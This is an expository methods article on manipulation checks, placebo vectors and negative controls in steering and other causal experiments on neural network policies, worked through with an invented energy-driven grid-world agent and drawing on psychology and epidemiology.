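# Manipulation checks, placebo interventions and negative controls in causal experiments on neural network policies

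## What a causal experiment on a policy does and how it can mislead

A policy is a neural network that maps what an agent observes to a probability for each available action. To find out why a policy acts as it does, researchers run experiments in which they change one thing, let everything else run, and watch the behaviour. The change is called an intervention, and the quantity it is meant to change, such as a goal, a belief or an energy level, is called the target variable. A shift in behaviour suggests, but does not prove, that the target variable causes the behaviour.

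A shift in output alone does not show that the intended concept caused it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) lists the rival explanations for language models: the intended concept, broad disruption of the network, an accident of how the researchers built the intervention, or a general tendency to oppose the user.

The checks against such rivals come from research on people. Social psychologists who induce a mood in volunteers also measure the mood, separately from the judgments they expect it to affect, and this measurement is a manipulation check. The placebo comes from medicine. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the placebo effect as improvement that comes simply from receiving a substance or undergoing a procedure, even one with no active therapeutic effect. Without a placebo group, researchers would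 credit that improvement to the drug. The negative control comes from epidemiology. It is an outcome that the exposure cannot plausibly affect, so an apparent effect on it reveals a flaw in the study. These methods transfer only loosely to networks in places. A dummy pill equalises what patients expect, but a grid-world policy has no such expectations, so its placebo equalises only the disturbance caused by tampering with the network at all.

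### Three places to intervene

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a policy that takes in a 64×64 colour image of a maze and outputs probabilities for five actions (four moves and standing still). During training, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and each action is either the next token (a word or part of one) or a tool call.

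The network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, to turn an observation into an action. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every observation. The maze policy has 32,768 activations at the one layer where Mini and colleagues worked.

Some agents also have controller variables, which are explicit quantities in the agent's control loop that the policy reads. Examples are an energy level, a gain, or a set-point, the value at which the agent tries to hold some internal quantity. The programmer who defined a controller variable knows what it stands for, but researchers have to work out what an activation means.

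An experimenter can therefore intervene in three places:

- **The input.** Mini and colleagues moved the cheese to another square of the maze and measured how likely the policy was to go there.
- **An activation.** They set a single activation, in a channel that tracks the cheese, to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching region of the maze and ignored the real cheese.
- **A controller variable.** Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, gave a foraging agent four noisy body signals and a fixed budget of accuracy to divide among them. When every signal was right 65% of the time, the agent survived 19.9% of its trials. When the most urgent signal was right 90% of the time and the others about 57%, it survived 41.4%. (Their agent plans with an explicit probabilistic model and is not a neural network policy,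 but the intervention has the same form.)

Grimbly and colleagues also ran a version that gave the extra accuracy to the *least* urgent signal. With the same budget and an equally uneven split, the agent did worse than with an even split, so unevenness alone cannot explain the gain. Most interventions on activations have no such clear opposite, which is a large part of why their controls are hard to design.

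### Steering vectors and how to measure them

The commonest intervention on activations adds a steering vector. The researchers collect examples that have some property and contrasting examples that lack it, run the network on both sets, and record the activations at one layer. They average each set and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

During a later run, researchers replace the activation h with h′ = h + c·v, where v is the steering vector and c is its strength. A negative c pushes away from the property. Mini and colleagues built a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the policy much less likely to go for cheese, but adding it, oddly, made no difference. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) applies the method to a grid-world policy by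 contrasting successful trips along one route with successful trips along another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applies it to language models, averaging over 204 to 900 pairs of opposed answers per behaviour.

If a network has only two activations, and they average (4, 6) with cheese in view and (1, 2) without it, then v = (3, 4).

The *norm* of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For (3, 4), it is √(9 + 16) = 5. The length of a raw steering vector depends on how well the examples agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that two large differences in opposite directions can cancel when averaged. Researchers therefore often rescale v to a standard length and use c to set the size of the push. Even then, the same c can affect different activations differently. *A Geometric Account of Activation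 Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the change in an activation's length from the change in its direction, and both depend on the original activation. For example, adding (3, 4) turns the activation (4, −3) by 45 degrees but turns (40, −30) by only about 6 degrees.

The *cosine* between two vectors measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction, while the cosine between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0, which means they are at a right angle. The vector (4, −3) also has length 5, so it could serve as an equal-norm control for v, which is a placebo of the same length. Vectors in a real network have thousands of entries, and a random direction is almost always close to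 a right angle from any given vector. Luo and colleagues drew 320 random directions and found that their cosines with the steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.014.

*Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With p for the unaltered policy and q for the altered one,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a)/q(a)],

where the sum runs over the actions a. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and an intervention moves them to 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.144. It is zero only when nothing has changed, and the order matters: swapping p and q gives 0.131. Two vectors of equal length can produce very different divergences, which is why equal length is a weak way to match a placebo to a treatment.

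### An invented example

The agent in this example is invented, and so are its numbers. Later sections use it again.

An agent in a grid world has an energy level between 0 and 1. The level falls as the agent moves and rises when it eats, and the policy receives it as input at every step. Some researchers suspect that low energy makes the agent seek food. They train a readout, a small model that estimates the energy level from the policy's activations. They build a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation at high energy from the mean at low energy, then add it to the activations during new runs without changing the energy level in the simulator.

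The readout's estimate falls by 0.40, food-seeking rises by 20 percentage points, and the agent moves 5% more slowly. The researchers then add an equal-norm placebo, a vector of the same length in a random direction. The estimate falls by 0.02 and food-seeking rises by 6 points.

"Low energy causes food-seeking" is a claim about a path in a causal graph, in which the edit changes the energy level and the energy level changes the behaviour. This claim can fail in four ways.

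### The edit missed

An edit can increase food-seeking without changing the network's representation of energy, for instance by directly raising the output for "step towards the food". A manipulation check tests for this. Here the check is the readout, which fell by 0.40. That is good evidence that the activations moved as expected, but weaker evidence that the policy now acts on a lower energy level.

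Behaviour is a poor guide to what an intervention changed inside a network. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a language model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, and found a small set of directions in which the model stores one bit of that state. When they flipped the bit, the model computed its next step from the flipped value in 80% of cases. A standard steering vector produced the wanted next step in 64.3% of cases, but the two changes to the activations had a median cosine of only 0.254, and at most 13.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the directions that store the bit. The model's answers alone would not have revealed this difference. Shih and colleagues allow that later layers might still convert the steering vector's effect into a change in the stored state.

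An intervention that misses its target can also produce a false negative. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, by the independent researcher Hayes (2026), studies the closest real counterparts to the invented agent. Its agents forage on a 7×7 grid, with energy as one of seven inputs. Neutralising the energy input affected behaviour less than it affected how well the agents' internal states predicted later outcomes. Energy may matter little to what these agents do, or they might be able to recover it from elsewhere, since a readout could still identify low-energy moments very well from internal features that excluded every explicit energy term.

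### The edit hit other things too

The invented agent also slowed down by 5%. A slower agent may linger near food it happened to pass, which would raise its food-seeking score even if energy had no effect. That is a side path, a route from the edit to the outcome that bypasses the target variable. Researchers look for side paths by testing specificity, the degree to which the edit leaves other variables unchanged, and by measuring negative-control outcomes, which energy should not affect but a side path might. Movement speed is an awkward negative control because low energy might reasonably slow an agent down. The researchers should have decided before the run whether they expected it to.

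Side effects of this sort are common. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) built a steering vector from texts produced in a psychology exercise, in which people write about a time when they were, or were not, in control of events. Steering a language model towards "in control" raised its reported sense of control, as intended. It also lowered the model's score for desire for predictability by 0.63 standard deviations (of the differences within each simulated person), although the writing exercise has no reliable effect on that score. The vector averages over whole texts, including the instructions, so it captures topic and wording along with the feeling of control. Fan accepted this deliberately, because the exercise also mixes them.

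An intervention that barely affects the few other variables a researcher checks can still change ones that weren't checked. Raj chose intervention strengths that kept accuracy on three benchmarks within 3 percentage points of normal, but the same interventions cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10.24 points on average.

### The strength was picked because it gave the answer

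Every edit has a strength, c, that the researchers choose. Suppose the energy edit does nothing, and the researchers try ten strengths on separate runs, measuring the change in food-seeking each time with a standard error of 5 points. The best of the ten will show a rise of about 7.7 points on average, from noise alone. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the strength before they look at the outcome, using some other criterion.

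Mini and colleagues tuned the value +5.5 by hand on one maze, and generally chose the size of their edits to make the policy easier to redirect. This is reasonable for showing that one activation *can* redirect the agent, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much that activation matters without intervention. Fan instead set the strengths after a small pilot on the manipulation check. Raj did use the behaviour to choose, but then fixed the choice and tested it on new examples, where the mean gain in the probability of the target answer was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the examples used for choosing.

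Testing on fresh examples guards against lucky results, but an effect may still depend on an intervention stronger than anything that occurs in the network's ordinary operation. Shih and colleagues tested steering vectors on two word tasks, present-to-past conversion and translation into Spanish. They found that the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the network's activations with and without the task. When scaled down to the length of that difference, the vectors had very little effect.

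### Any disturbance would have done the same

The placebo lowered the energy estimate by 0.02 and raised food-seeking by 6 points. If food-seeking rose in proportion to the fall in the estimate, the placebo would have raised it by only 1 point, one twentieth of the edit's 20. Something other than the energy estimate is therefore raising food-seeking, and the edit may well have the same side effect. Subtracting the placebo's effect from the edit's leaves 14 points, but this figure assumes that the two vectors disturb the policy equally.

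Arbitrary damage can change a network's behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an untargeted skip of one component in a single layer changed the agent's action in up to 29.2% of cases. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction moved the measured behaviour by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points at two strengths, though the directions under test had much larger effects. A placebo can also be chosen deliberately. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing a direction that had failed the study's own selection test, on the reasoning that if this also changed behaviour, the removal procedure must be disturbing the model in some general way.

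A placebo's effect also varies between networks. Shih and colleagues used vectors of equal length and found that a Llama model responded selectively to the steering vector for its task, while a Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions.

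## Causal theory: what each check can and cannot show

The claim that low energy causes the invented agent's food-seeking is a chain of two arrows, where an arrow means "affects":

edit → energy → food-seeking

"Energy" here is the level that the network represents. A side path may run alongside the chain:

edit → something else → food-seeking

The "something else" might be general disruption, slower movement or a direct push on the output for "step towards the food".

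### The ideal intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions under which changing one thing reveals its effect on another. Applied to the energy edit, they are:

1. The edit changes energy.
2. While the edit is in force, energy depends on the edit alone and no longer on its usual causes.
3. Every route from the edit to food-seeking runs through energy.
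4. The edit is statistically independent of any other cause of food-seeking that acts by a route outside energy.

In a simulator, researchers can easily make an intervention independent of other causes by starting an edited and an unedited run from the same state. Giving the intervention sole control over its target is harder. A steering vector adds a fixed amount to the existing activations, so the represented energy still rises when the agent eats. Philosophers call this kind of intervention *soft*. Setting an activation to a fixed value, as Mini and colleagues did with +5.5, comes closer to sole control, at least over that one activation. A soft edit can still support a causal conclusion if researchers assign it at random and it acts only through the target.

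That last condition is hard to meet because an intervention can change several variables at once. Such an intervention is called *fat-handed*, like a hand too thick to press one piano key without its neighbours. The term comes from Richard Scheines, and Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter later applied it to the relation between a mechanism and its parts. The extra changes are a problem only if they affect the outcome without going through the target. Suppose an edit lowers an agent's represented energy and the agent slows down. The slowing is part of energy's effect if the low represented energy caused it, but it belongs to a side path if the edit slowed the agent directly.

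In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be fat-handed and soft, and that no conceptual tools yet exist for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. He adds that psychologists can realistically hold confounders fixed only across groups, and that group findings do not support conclusions about individuals. Researchers studying a network can avoid the problem with group findings by running the same agent twice from the same state. Fat-handedness remains a problem for them, because a steering vector changes thousands of activations at once and nobody knows what all of them do.

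An edit can also go wrong without a side path if its target is badly defined. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, with LDL, which raises the risk of it. The same total can come from different mixtures with different risks, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. The invented agent's readout could have the same defect. Suppose the network represents the current energy level and the time since the last meal separately, and the readout blends them. Two edits could then each lower the estimate by 0.40 but have quite different effects on food-seeking.

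### Which arrow each check tests

A manipulation check tests whether the edit changes energy. It would pass equally well if energy had no influence on the agent's behaviour, or if the edit had a large effect on behaviour that bypassed energy.

Researchers can test for the side path with a placebo, which changes the intervention but keeps the outcome, or with a negative-control outcome, where they keep the intervention and measure something else. Epidemiologists call the two checks negative-control exposures and negative-control outcomes.

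None of these checks tests the arrow from energy to food-seeking. Researchers infer that arrow from the effect that remains after they confirm the first arrow and account for the side path. The size of the remaining effect depends on assumptions, which can be identified from the arithmetic.

### Turning the checks into an estimate

Dividing the edit's 20-point rise in food-seeking by its 0.40 fall in the readout's estimate gives

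20 / 0.40 = 50 points per unit of energy.

A full unit is the whole range from 0 to 1, so this is a rate, not a prediction for any real run. Statisticians call it an instrumental-variable estimate. *Secondary Benefits of Manipulation Checks* says that manipulation checks are commonly used to compute this estimate in place of the plain effect of assigning people to a treatment. The estimate is correct only if there is no side path, and the placebo result has already made that doubtful.

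The placebo's own figures, a fall of 0.02 and a rise of 6 points, allow a correction. Let b be the effect of a one-unit fall in energy and s the effect of the side path, and suppose that effects simply add up. Then

edit: 20 = 0.40·b + s
placebo: 6 = 0.02·b + s

Subtracting the second line from the first removes s:

b = (20 − 6) / (0.40 − 0.02) ≈ 37 points per unit.

On this account about 14.7 of the edit's 20 points come through energy and 5.3 through the side path. The correction looks modest and reasonable. However, both lines contain the same s, and nothing in the data establishes that. If the edit's side effect is r times the placebo's, the estimate becomes

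b = (20 − 6r) / (0.40 − 0.02r).

| Edit's side effect, as a multiple of the placebo's (r) | Effect of energy (points per unit) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 44 |
| 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 3⅓ | 0 |

All five rows fit the observations perfectly. If the edit disturbs the policy a little over three times as much as the placebo does, energy has no effect. A multiple of that size is plausible because the edit comes from differences between real activations, and later layers may respond more strongly to directions that occur when the policy runs normally than to the placebo's random direction. The Qwen model that Shih and colleagues tested responded to several structured directions that were unrelated to its task.

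In epidemiology, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call this assumption "bias equivalence". It treats the false effect found with a negative-control outcome as equal to the bias in the effect of interest. They consider it restrictive and probably unrealistic, especially when the two outcomes use different scales. They advise that weaker assumptions that yield only a range may sometimes be better than strong ones that yield a single number. The energy researchers could follow this advice by arguing for limits on r. If they could justify limits of 0.5 and 2, they would report an effect of 22 to 44 points per unit. The evidence for those limits would have to come from something other than food-seeking, and finding such evidence is the unsolved part of impact matching.

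The assumption that effects add up can fail even when the side path is the same for both vectors. Suppose a fall in energy has no effect until it reaches 0.30, and then adds a fixed 14 points. The placebo then adds 6 points, all from the side path, and the edit adds 20. The formula still gives 37 points per unit, so it predicts a rise of 3.7 points when energy falls by 0.10, but the true rise is zero.

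Ceilings cause a different error. Suppose the agent seeks food in 75% of unedited runs and cannot exceed 95%, because no food is within reach in the other 5%. Low energy alone would raise the rate to 95%. The disturbance alone would add a few points, but it adds nothing when low energy has already raised the rate to the ceiling. Subtracting the placebo's 6 points from the edit's 20 therefore gives an estimate of 14 points, which is too low because low energy alone would add 20.

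The denominator is also uncertain, because 0.40 is only the readout's estimate. If the readout registers twice the change that later layers respond to, the true effect per unit is about 74 rather than 37. The ratio also becomes very unstable when an edit barely moves its target. If the estimate had fallen by only 0.04, an error of 0.02 either way would put the true fall between 0.02 and 0.06, and the effect per unit could vary threefold.

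### The logic of negative controls

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, popularised the method among epidemiologists, who mostly cannot assign exposures at random. The idea came from laboratory scientists, who routinely leave out the key ingredient of a treatment, or measure something it cannot affect, to see whether an effect appears anyway. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate the requirements that the exposure must not cause the control outcome and that this outcome must be open to the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest.

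The usual bias in an observational study is confounding, where a common cause, such as poverty, affects both who receives a drug and who falls ill. An experiment on a policy has no such confounding, because the researchers decide which runs to edit. The bias to look for is the side path, so the control outcome must be one that the side path could affect but energy does not.

Suppose the researchers count how often the agent bumps into walls, assuming that a hungry agent steers as well as a full one. If the edit doubles the rate of bumping, it must have changed something other than energy, so it is fat-handed. This does not establish that the same disturbance raised food-seeking, let alone by how much, since an agent that steers badly might find less food.

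Suppose instead that the agent bumps into walls at the same rate. That counts against general clumsiness, but it doesn't rule out a direct push on the output for "step towards the food", which would also leave wall-bumping unchanged. A better control for that side path would be how often the agent approaches an inedible object that looks like food. If the agent can tell the objects apart, energy should have little influence on that rate, while a general tendency to approach things of that shape would show up in it.

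According to Penning de Vries and Groenwold, a null result on the control rules out bias in the main result only if every bias in the main result would also appear in the control. A positive result on the control counts against the main result only if every bias in the control would also appear in the main result. Researchers rarely know that either condition holds, so negative controls can miss real bias or suggest bias that isn't there.

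Even a well-chosen control outcome can show no effect when the main result is biased. Two side effects may cancel, as when disruption makes the agent bump into more walls but slower movement means it reaches fewer of them. The sample may also be too small. If food-seeking is ten times as sensitive to the disturbance as wall-bumping, a false 10-point rise in food-seeking would come with only a 1-point rise in bumping, which could be lost in the noise. A test that can detect a small effect on the control may therefore still miss a small bias in the main result. Penning de Vries and Groenwold complain that statistical power calculations usually ignore the relation between the two.

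*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) places negative controls in a wider tradition of tests designed to falsify a claim. Economists, for example, look for the "effect" of a law in the years before it was passed. The paper draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, which holds that passing a test makes a claim more credible only if the test would probably have exposed a flaw had there been one. For the energy edit, checking that the rate of wall-bumping is unchanged is a severe test of whether the edit left the agent's steering intact, but it hardly tests whether the edit left the tendency to approach objects intact.

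Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias the control was meant to detect and only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias. They ask researchers to state in advance which bias they expect, in which direction, and what they will count as a null result. This would also help in experiments on networks, where a researcher can measure dozens of behaviours after the fact and report only the ones that did not change.

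Another approach uses many imperfect controls instead of one perfect control. Bots and colleagues describe how Schuemie and colleagues collect dozens of negative controls, fit a normal distribution to the false effects these produce, and judge the real effect against that distribution instead of against zero. If many placebo vectors raised food-seeking by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the edit's 20 points would lie 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. However, the pool must represent the biases that affect the real result. Even a thousand random vectors may not show what a structured vector without the energy content does.

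### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists have used manipulation checks for decades and still disagree about whether they are worth having. In *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017) surveyed 101 researchers at a conference in Geneva. About 78% called a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment, a view Fayant and colleagues think is wrong.

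Their argument goes back to a 1998 paper by Sigall and Mills, who described an experiment to the people in their survey. In it, students hear a speaker who has declared either a strong or a slight commitment to student activities, and they agree more with the strongly committed speaker. The researchers believe the students agree more because they find her more likeable, and they check this by asking the students to rate her likeability. The students do rate the strongly committed speaker as more likeable. But she may also seem to have higher status, or put them in a better mood, and the likeability rating cannot rule out either explanation. A failed check would not refute the likeability explanation either, since the rating scale might be a poor one.

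Sigall and Mills allowed one exception, for experiments where the outcome does not change. If the students had rated the committed speaker as more likeable but agreed with her no more often, the check would suggest that the manipulation worked and the hypothesis was wrong. Fayant and colleagues doubt even this, because the ratings might reflect something that accompanies likeability rather than likeability itself.

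They also worry that a check gives false confidence. Half of the people surveyed read a version of the experiment with a successful check, and half read a version without one. Their certainty in the causal claim averaged 5.12 out of 10 with the check and 4.53 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.15), so the evidence for this worry is thin. More revealingly, 71% of those who read the version without a check said that adding one would make the conclusion safe, but only 40% of those who read the version with a check said that it did.

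On the side path, Fayant and colleagues are right, and the causal graph shows why: a manipulation check concerns a different arrow. Their dismissal of failed checks carries over less well to networks. A psychologist has no independent access to a student's liking for a speaker with which to test the rating scale. The energy researchers know the true level at every step of an unedited run, so they can find out how accurate their readout is before relying on it. If an accurate readout does not move, the edit has probably missed. (Accuracy on normal activations does not guarantee accuracy on edited ones.)

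Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, raise a different objection, that asking people about their state can change it. In one experiment they describe, making people sad lowered their ratings of their lives in general, but the effect vanished when the researchers first asked them about their feelings, apparently because the question led people to attribute their mood to the experiment. Asking can also intensify a feeling, for example by turning vague annoyance into anger. Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 articles in five journals and found manipulation checks in 204. In 180 of those, the check was verbal and always came at the same point in the procedure, so the researchers could not tell whether it had altered the result.

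A readout computed from recorded activations does not affect the network's later behavior, because the calculation does not feed back into the network. But researchers sometimes check a language model by asking it a question, and if the question and answer stay in the conversation, they become part of the input for everything that follows. For experiments on people, Hauser and colleagues propose running the experiment both with and without the check. With a model, researchers can copy the conversation, ask the question in the copy and let the original continue without it.

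Moving the check to the end does not solve the problem in experiments on people either. Hauser and colleagues point out that someone who has already punished an enemy may no longer report any hostility. Similarly, an edit that lowers the invented agent's represented energy could send it to the food. Its energy would recover once it ate, and a readout at the end of the run would show no fall. The check would then fail in the runs where the edit worked best, so the researchers should take the reading when they make the edit.

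Psychologists often skip these questions. Chester and Lasko (2020), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from a year's issues of a leading journal. Researchers had created the vast majority for the study at hand, and roughly two fifths had no support beyond seeming plausible. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*, only 9% had a citation for their validation as well as a pilot test or manipulation check.

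A check can also measure the wrong thing. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* discusses exercises in which people recall an event, like the one that Fan turned into a steering vector. If the researchers then ask how much control the person had *in that event*, a correct answer shows only that the person remembered a suitable event, not that they feel in control now. Similarly, a readout from a network may pick up the topic of the text instead of the network's state.

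There is little evidence that including a manipulation check changes a study's results. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral dilemmas, included 58 effect sizes from studies with a manipulation check and 51 from studies without one. The pooled effect in studies with successful checks did not differ significantly from that in the others. Since 56 of the 58 effect sizes had a successful check, either the manipulations nearly always worked or studies with failed checks were rarely published.

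*Making inferential leaps* (2022) argues that psychologists use manipulation checks as a "Band-Aid" for doubts about validity, and should put more effort into testing whether a manipulation is specific and casting doubt on rival explanations. This advice seems right for neural networks too. A manipulation check is easy to run and can reveal that an edit failed to change its target, but experiments also need controls that test whether the edit affected behaviour through something other than the target.

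### Why researchers should not drop runs that fail the check

Discarding runs that failed a check can bias the estimated effect. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that selecting on anything measured after the treatment can undo the benefit of random assignment. Varaine (2023) gives an illustrative case in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*. Researchers may still want to discard these runs, and for a sound reason. AJPS's *No Harm in Checking* (2018) explains that inattentive participants in online surveys pull the estimated effect towards zero, and edited runs in which the edit did not take would do the same.

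In the energy example, suppose that energy has no effect on food-seeking and the edit has no side path. The researchers make 200 edited and 200 unedited runs. Food is in view at the start of half the runs in each group. The agent seeks food in 80% of those runs and in 40% of the others. Both groups average 60%, which correctly indicates no effect.

Now suppose seeing food lowers the readout's estimate. The researchers keep an edited run if the estimate is low, as it should be after the edit, and an unedited run if it is high.

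| | Kept, food in view | Kept, no food in view | Food-seeking in kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | (72 + 12) / 120 = 70% |
| Unedited | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 | (24 + 36) / 120 = 50% |

Dropping the failures has produced a spurious 20-point effect. Most of the edited runs that pass have food in view, while most of the unedited runs that pass do not. The pass rate is 60% in both groups, so comparing pass rates would not have revealed the problem.

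The simplest remedy is to keep every run and report the effect of making the edit, whether or not it took hold. The ratio estimate divides that effect by the average change in the readout. This corrects for edits that did not take hold, but again only if there is no side path. Researchers can also safely screen runs on anything they measure *before* the edit, such as whether food is in view.

With networks, unlike with people, researchers can also run each starting state both with and without the edit. They take the reading before the agent acts, and keep or drop the two runs together. In the example, the agent seeks food in 70% of the 120 edited runs that pass the check. It also seeks food in 70% of the paired unedited runs, which start from the same 120 states, 90 with food in view and 30 without. Pairing the runs removes the false effect, but the comparison now covers only the states in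 which the edit takes effect.

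## Readout studies: did the intervention change its target?

A manipulation check is only as good as the researchers' access to the target variable, and that access depends on where they intervene.

Controller variables are the easiest to check, because the program stores them and researchers can log their values. But if researchers set the invented agent's energy to 0.3 in the simulator, the control loop may recalculate it from the last meal before the policy next runs, so the policy never receives that value. They should therefore log the value the policy reads, at the step when it reads it. Even then, the policy may be able to recover its true energy from other inputs, as Hayes's foraging agents might.

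### Inputs: did the policy register the change?

Researchers who edit an input know exactly what they changed, but not what information the policy extracted from it. Studies of language models usually check this using the model's text output, either by counting words or by asking the model questions.

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) put ten language-model agents in a simulated residential facility where the pressure to accept coercion grew over 15 turns. Some agents received an alignment prefix, about 200 tokens of instructions to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. The check passed if agents used protective words more than 1.2 times as often with the prefix as without it.

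| Model | Ratio in Japanese | Ratio in English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.99 | 1.17 |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next had both passed a pilot with three runs per condition. Fukui replaced an earlier Qwen model that failed the pilot. Choosing models that clear a threshold in a few runs favours those that passed partly by chance, so the lower ratios in the main runs are not very surprising.

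The prefix still affected the models that failed the check. Fukui's main outcome is an index of "collective pathology", which adds the rates of private monologue and sexual content and subtracts the rate of protective language. In English, the prefix lowered this index for GPT-4o-mini by 1.21 standard deviations (p = 0.012), although protective vocabulary stayed the same, so the fall must have come mainly from the other two components. Fukui concedes that it is unclear how the prefix changed behaviour in these models. There is also a problem with Llama, which passed the check, because the check and the index both measure protective language. Any gain in Llama's protective vocabulary therefore automatically lowers its index.

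In another experiment in the same study, the check passed because the instruction changed the words it counted, although the agents' underlying attitude stayed much the same. Fukui told agents to address people by name instead of speaking to the group. In Japanese, the ratio of group words to individual words fell from 309.5 to 42.9. But about 86% of protective remarks still appealed to group harmony, compared with about 89% in an earlier experiment without the instruction. Some agents had just put a name in front of the old message, as in "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together".

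In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four language models bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the researchers counted how many plans stated the payment rule correctly. One treatment reworded the rules to say that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids. This removed the phrase "second-highest", which the count relied on. A lower count might mean only that the models no longer had the phrase to copy, so Zhu and colleagues do not interpret it as a loss of understanding.

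Two of their other treatments show a word count erring in both directions:

- One told the models that their bid decides whether they win and not what they pay. The average bidding error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, but not one of the 600 plans repeated the point.
- The other told them to consider the worst case for each bid. Worst-case language rose from 2% of plans to 43%, but the error barely moved, from $3.24 to $3.07.

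A researcher who relied on the plans would have passed the treatment that did not help and failed the one that did. The models may have absorbed the point about payment without writing it down, or bid better for some other reason. The result may also be specific to weaker models, since an independent language-model judge found an explanation of why honest bidding is safe in 2.7% of these plans, compared with 45% of plans from more capable models.

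Questionnaires have a different weakness. In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored low when given only the questions and high when it first received a story about a traumatic event. Adding a relaxation text after the story brought the score part of the way back down. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, object that language models learn from text describing how people answer such questions after a trauma. GPT-4 may have just continued the story in the most likely way.

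Schulz and Scheuber tested this idea by asking three models from other developers to predict what a person would score after reading the same texts. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall in GPT-4's score. The questionnaire therefore cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. GPT-4 may still have had such a state, because a model that had one would give the same answers. The predictions missed two results. GPT-4's score had also fallen after a vacuum-cleaner manual, which Ben-Zion and colleagues used as a neutral control, but this fall did not reappear in new runs on four models. In repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted, and Schulz and Scheuber consider this a starting point for studying that model's internals. They also audited 43 published studies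 that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out text continuation as an explanation.

### Activations: a reading that did not help to build the edit

Researchers who edit a network's activations can use exactly the same input for the treated and untreated runs, so a difference in the text cannot explain a difference in the answers. But they need a readout to measure what the edit changed, and it is easy to choose one that would almost always indicate success, even if the edit missed its target.

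Suppose the energy researchers use a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If w stands for the weights, adding c·v to the activations changes the estimate by

c·(w·v).

This expression doesn't depend on anything the later layers compute, so the researchers could have calculated the fall of 0.40 before running the agent. A linear readout at the edited layer therefore confirms only that the program added the vector and that the vector and the readout point in similar directions, as they usually do when researchers build both from the same examples.

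The check becomes informative if the researchers train the readout on episodes they did not use to build the vector, and also place a readout several layers later, because later layers can undo a change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar effect in experiments that delete part of a network, where redundant pathways sometimes compensate and the behaviour stays the same. The invented agent's later layers could easily undo the edit, because the agent receives its true energy level as an input at every step. If the estimate falls by 0.40 at the edited layer and by 0.35 at the later one, the change has persisted. If it falls by only 0.03 at the later layer, the policy has mostly restored the old value, and the 20-point rise in food-seeking probably has another cause.

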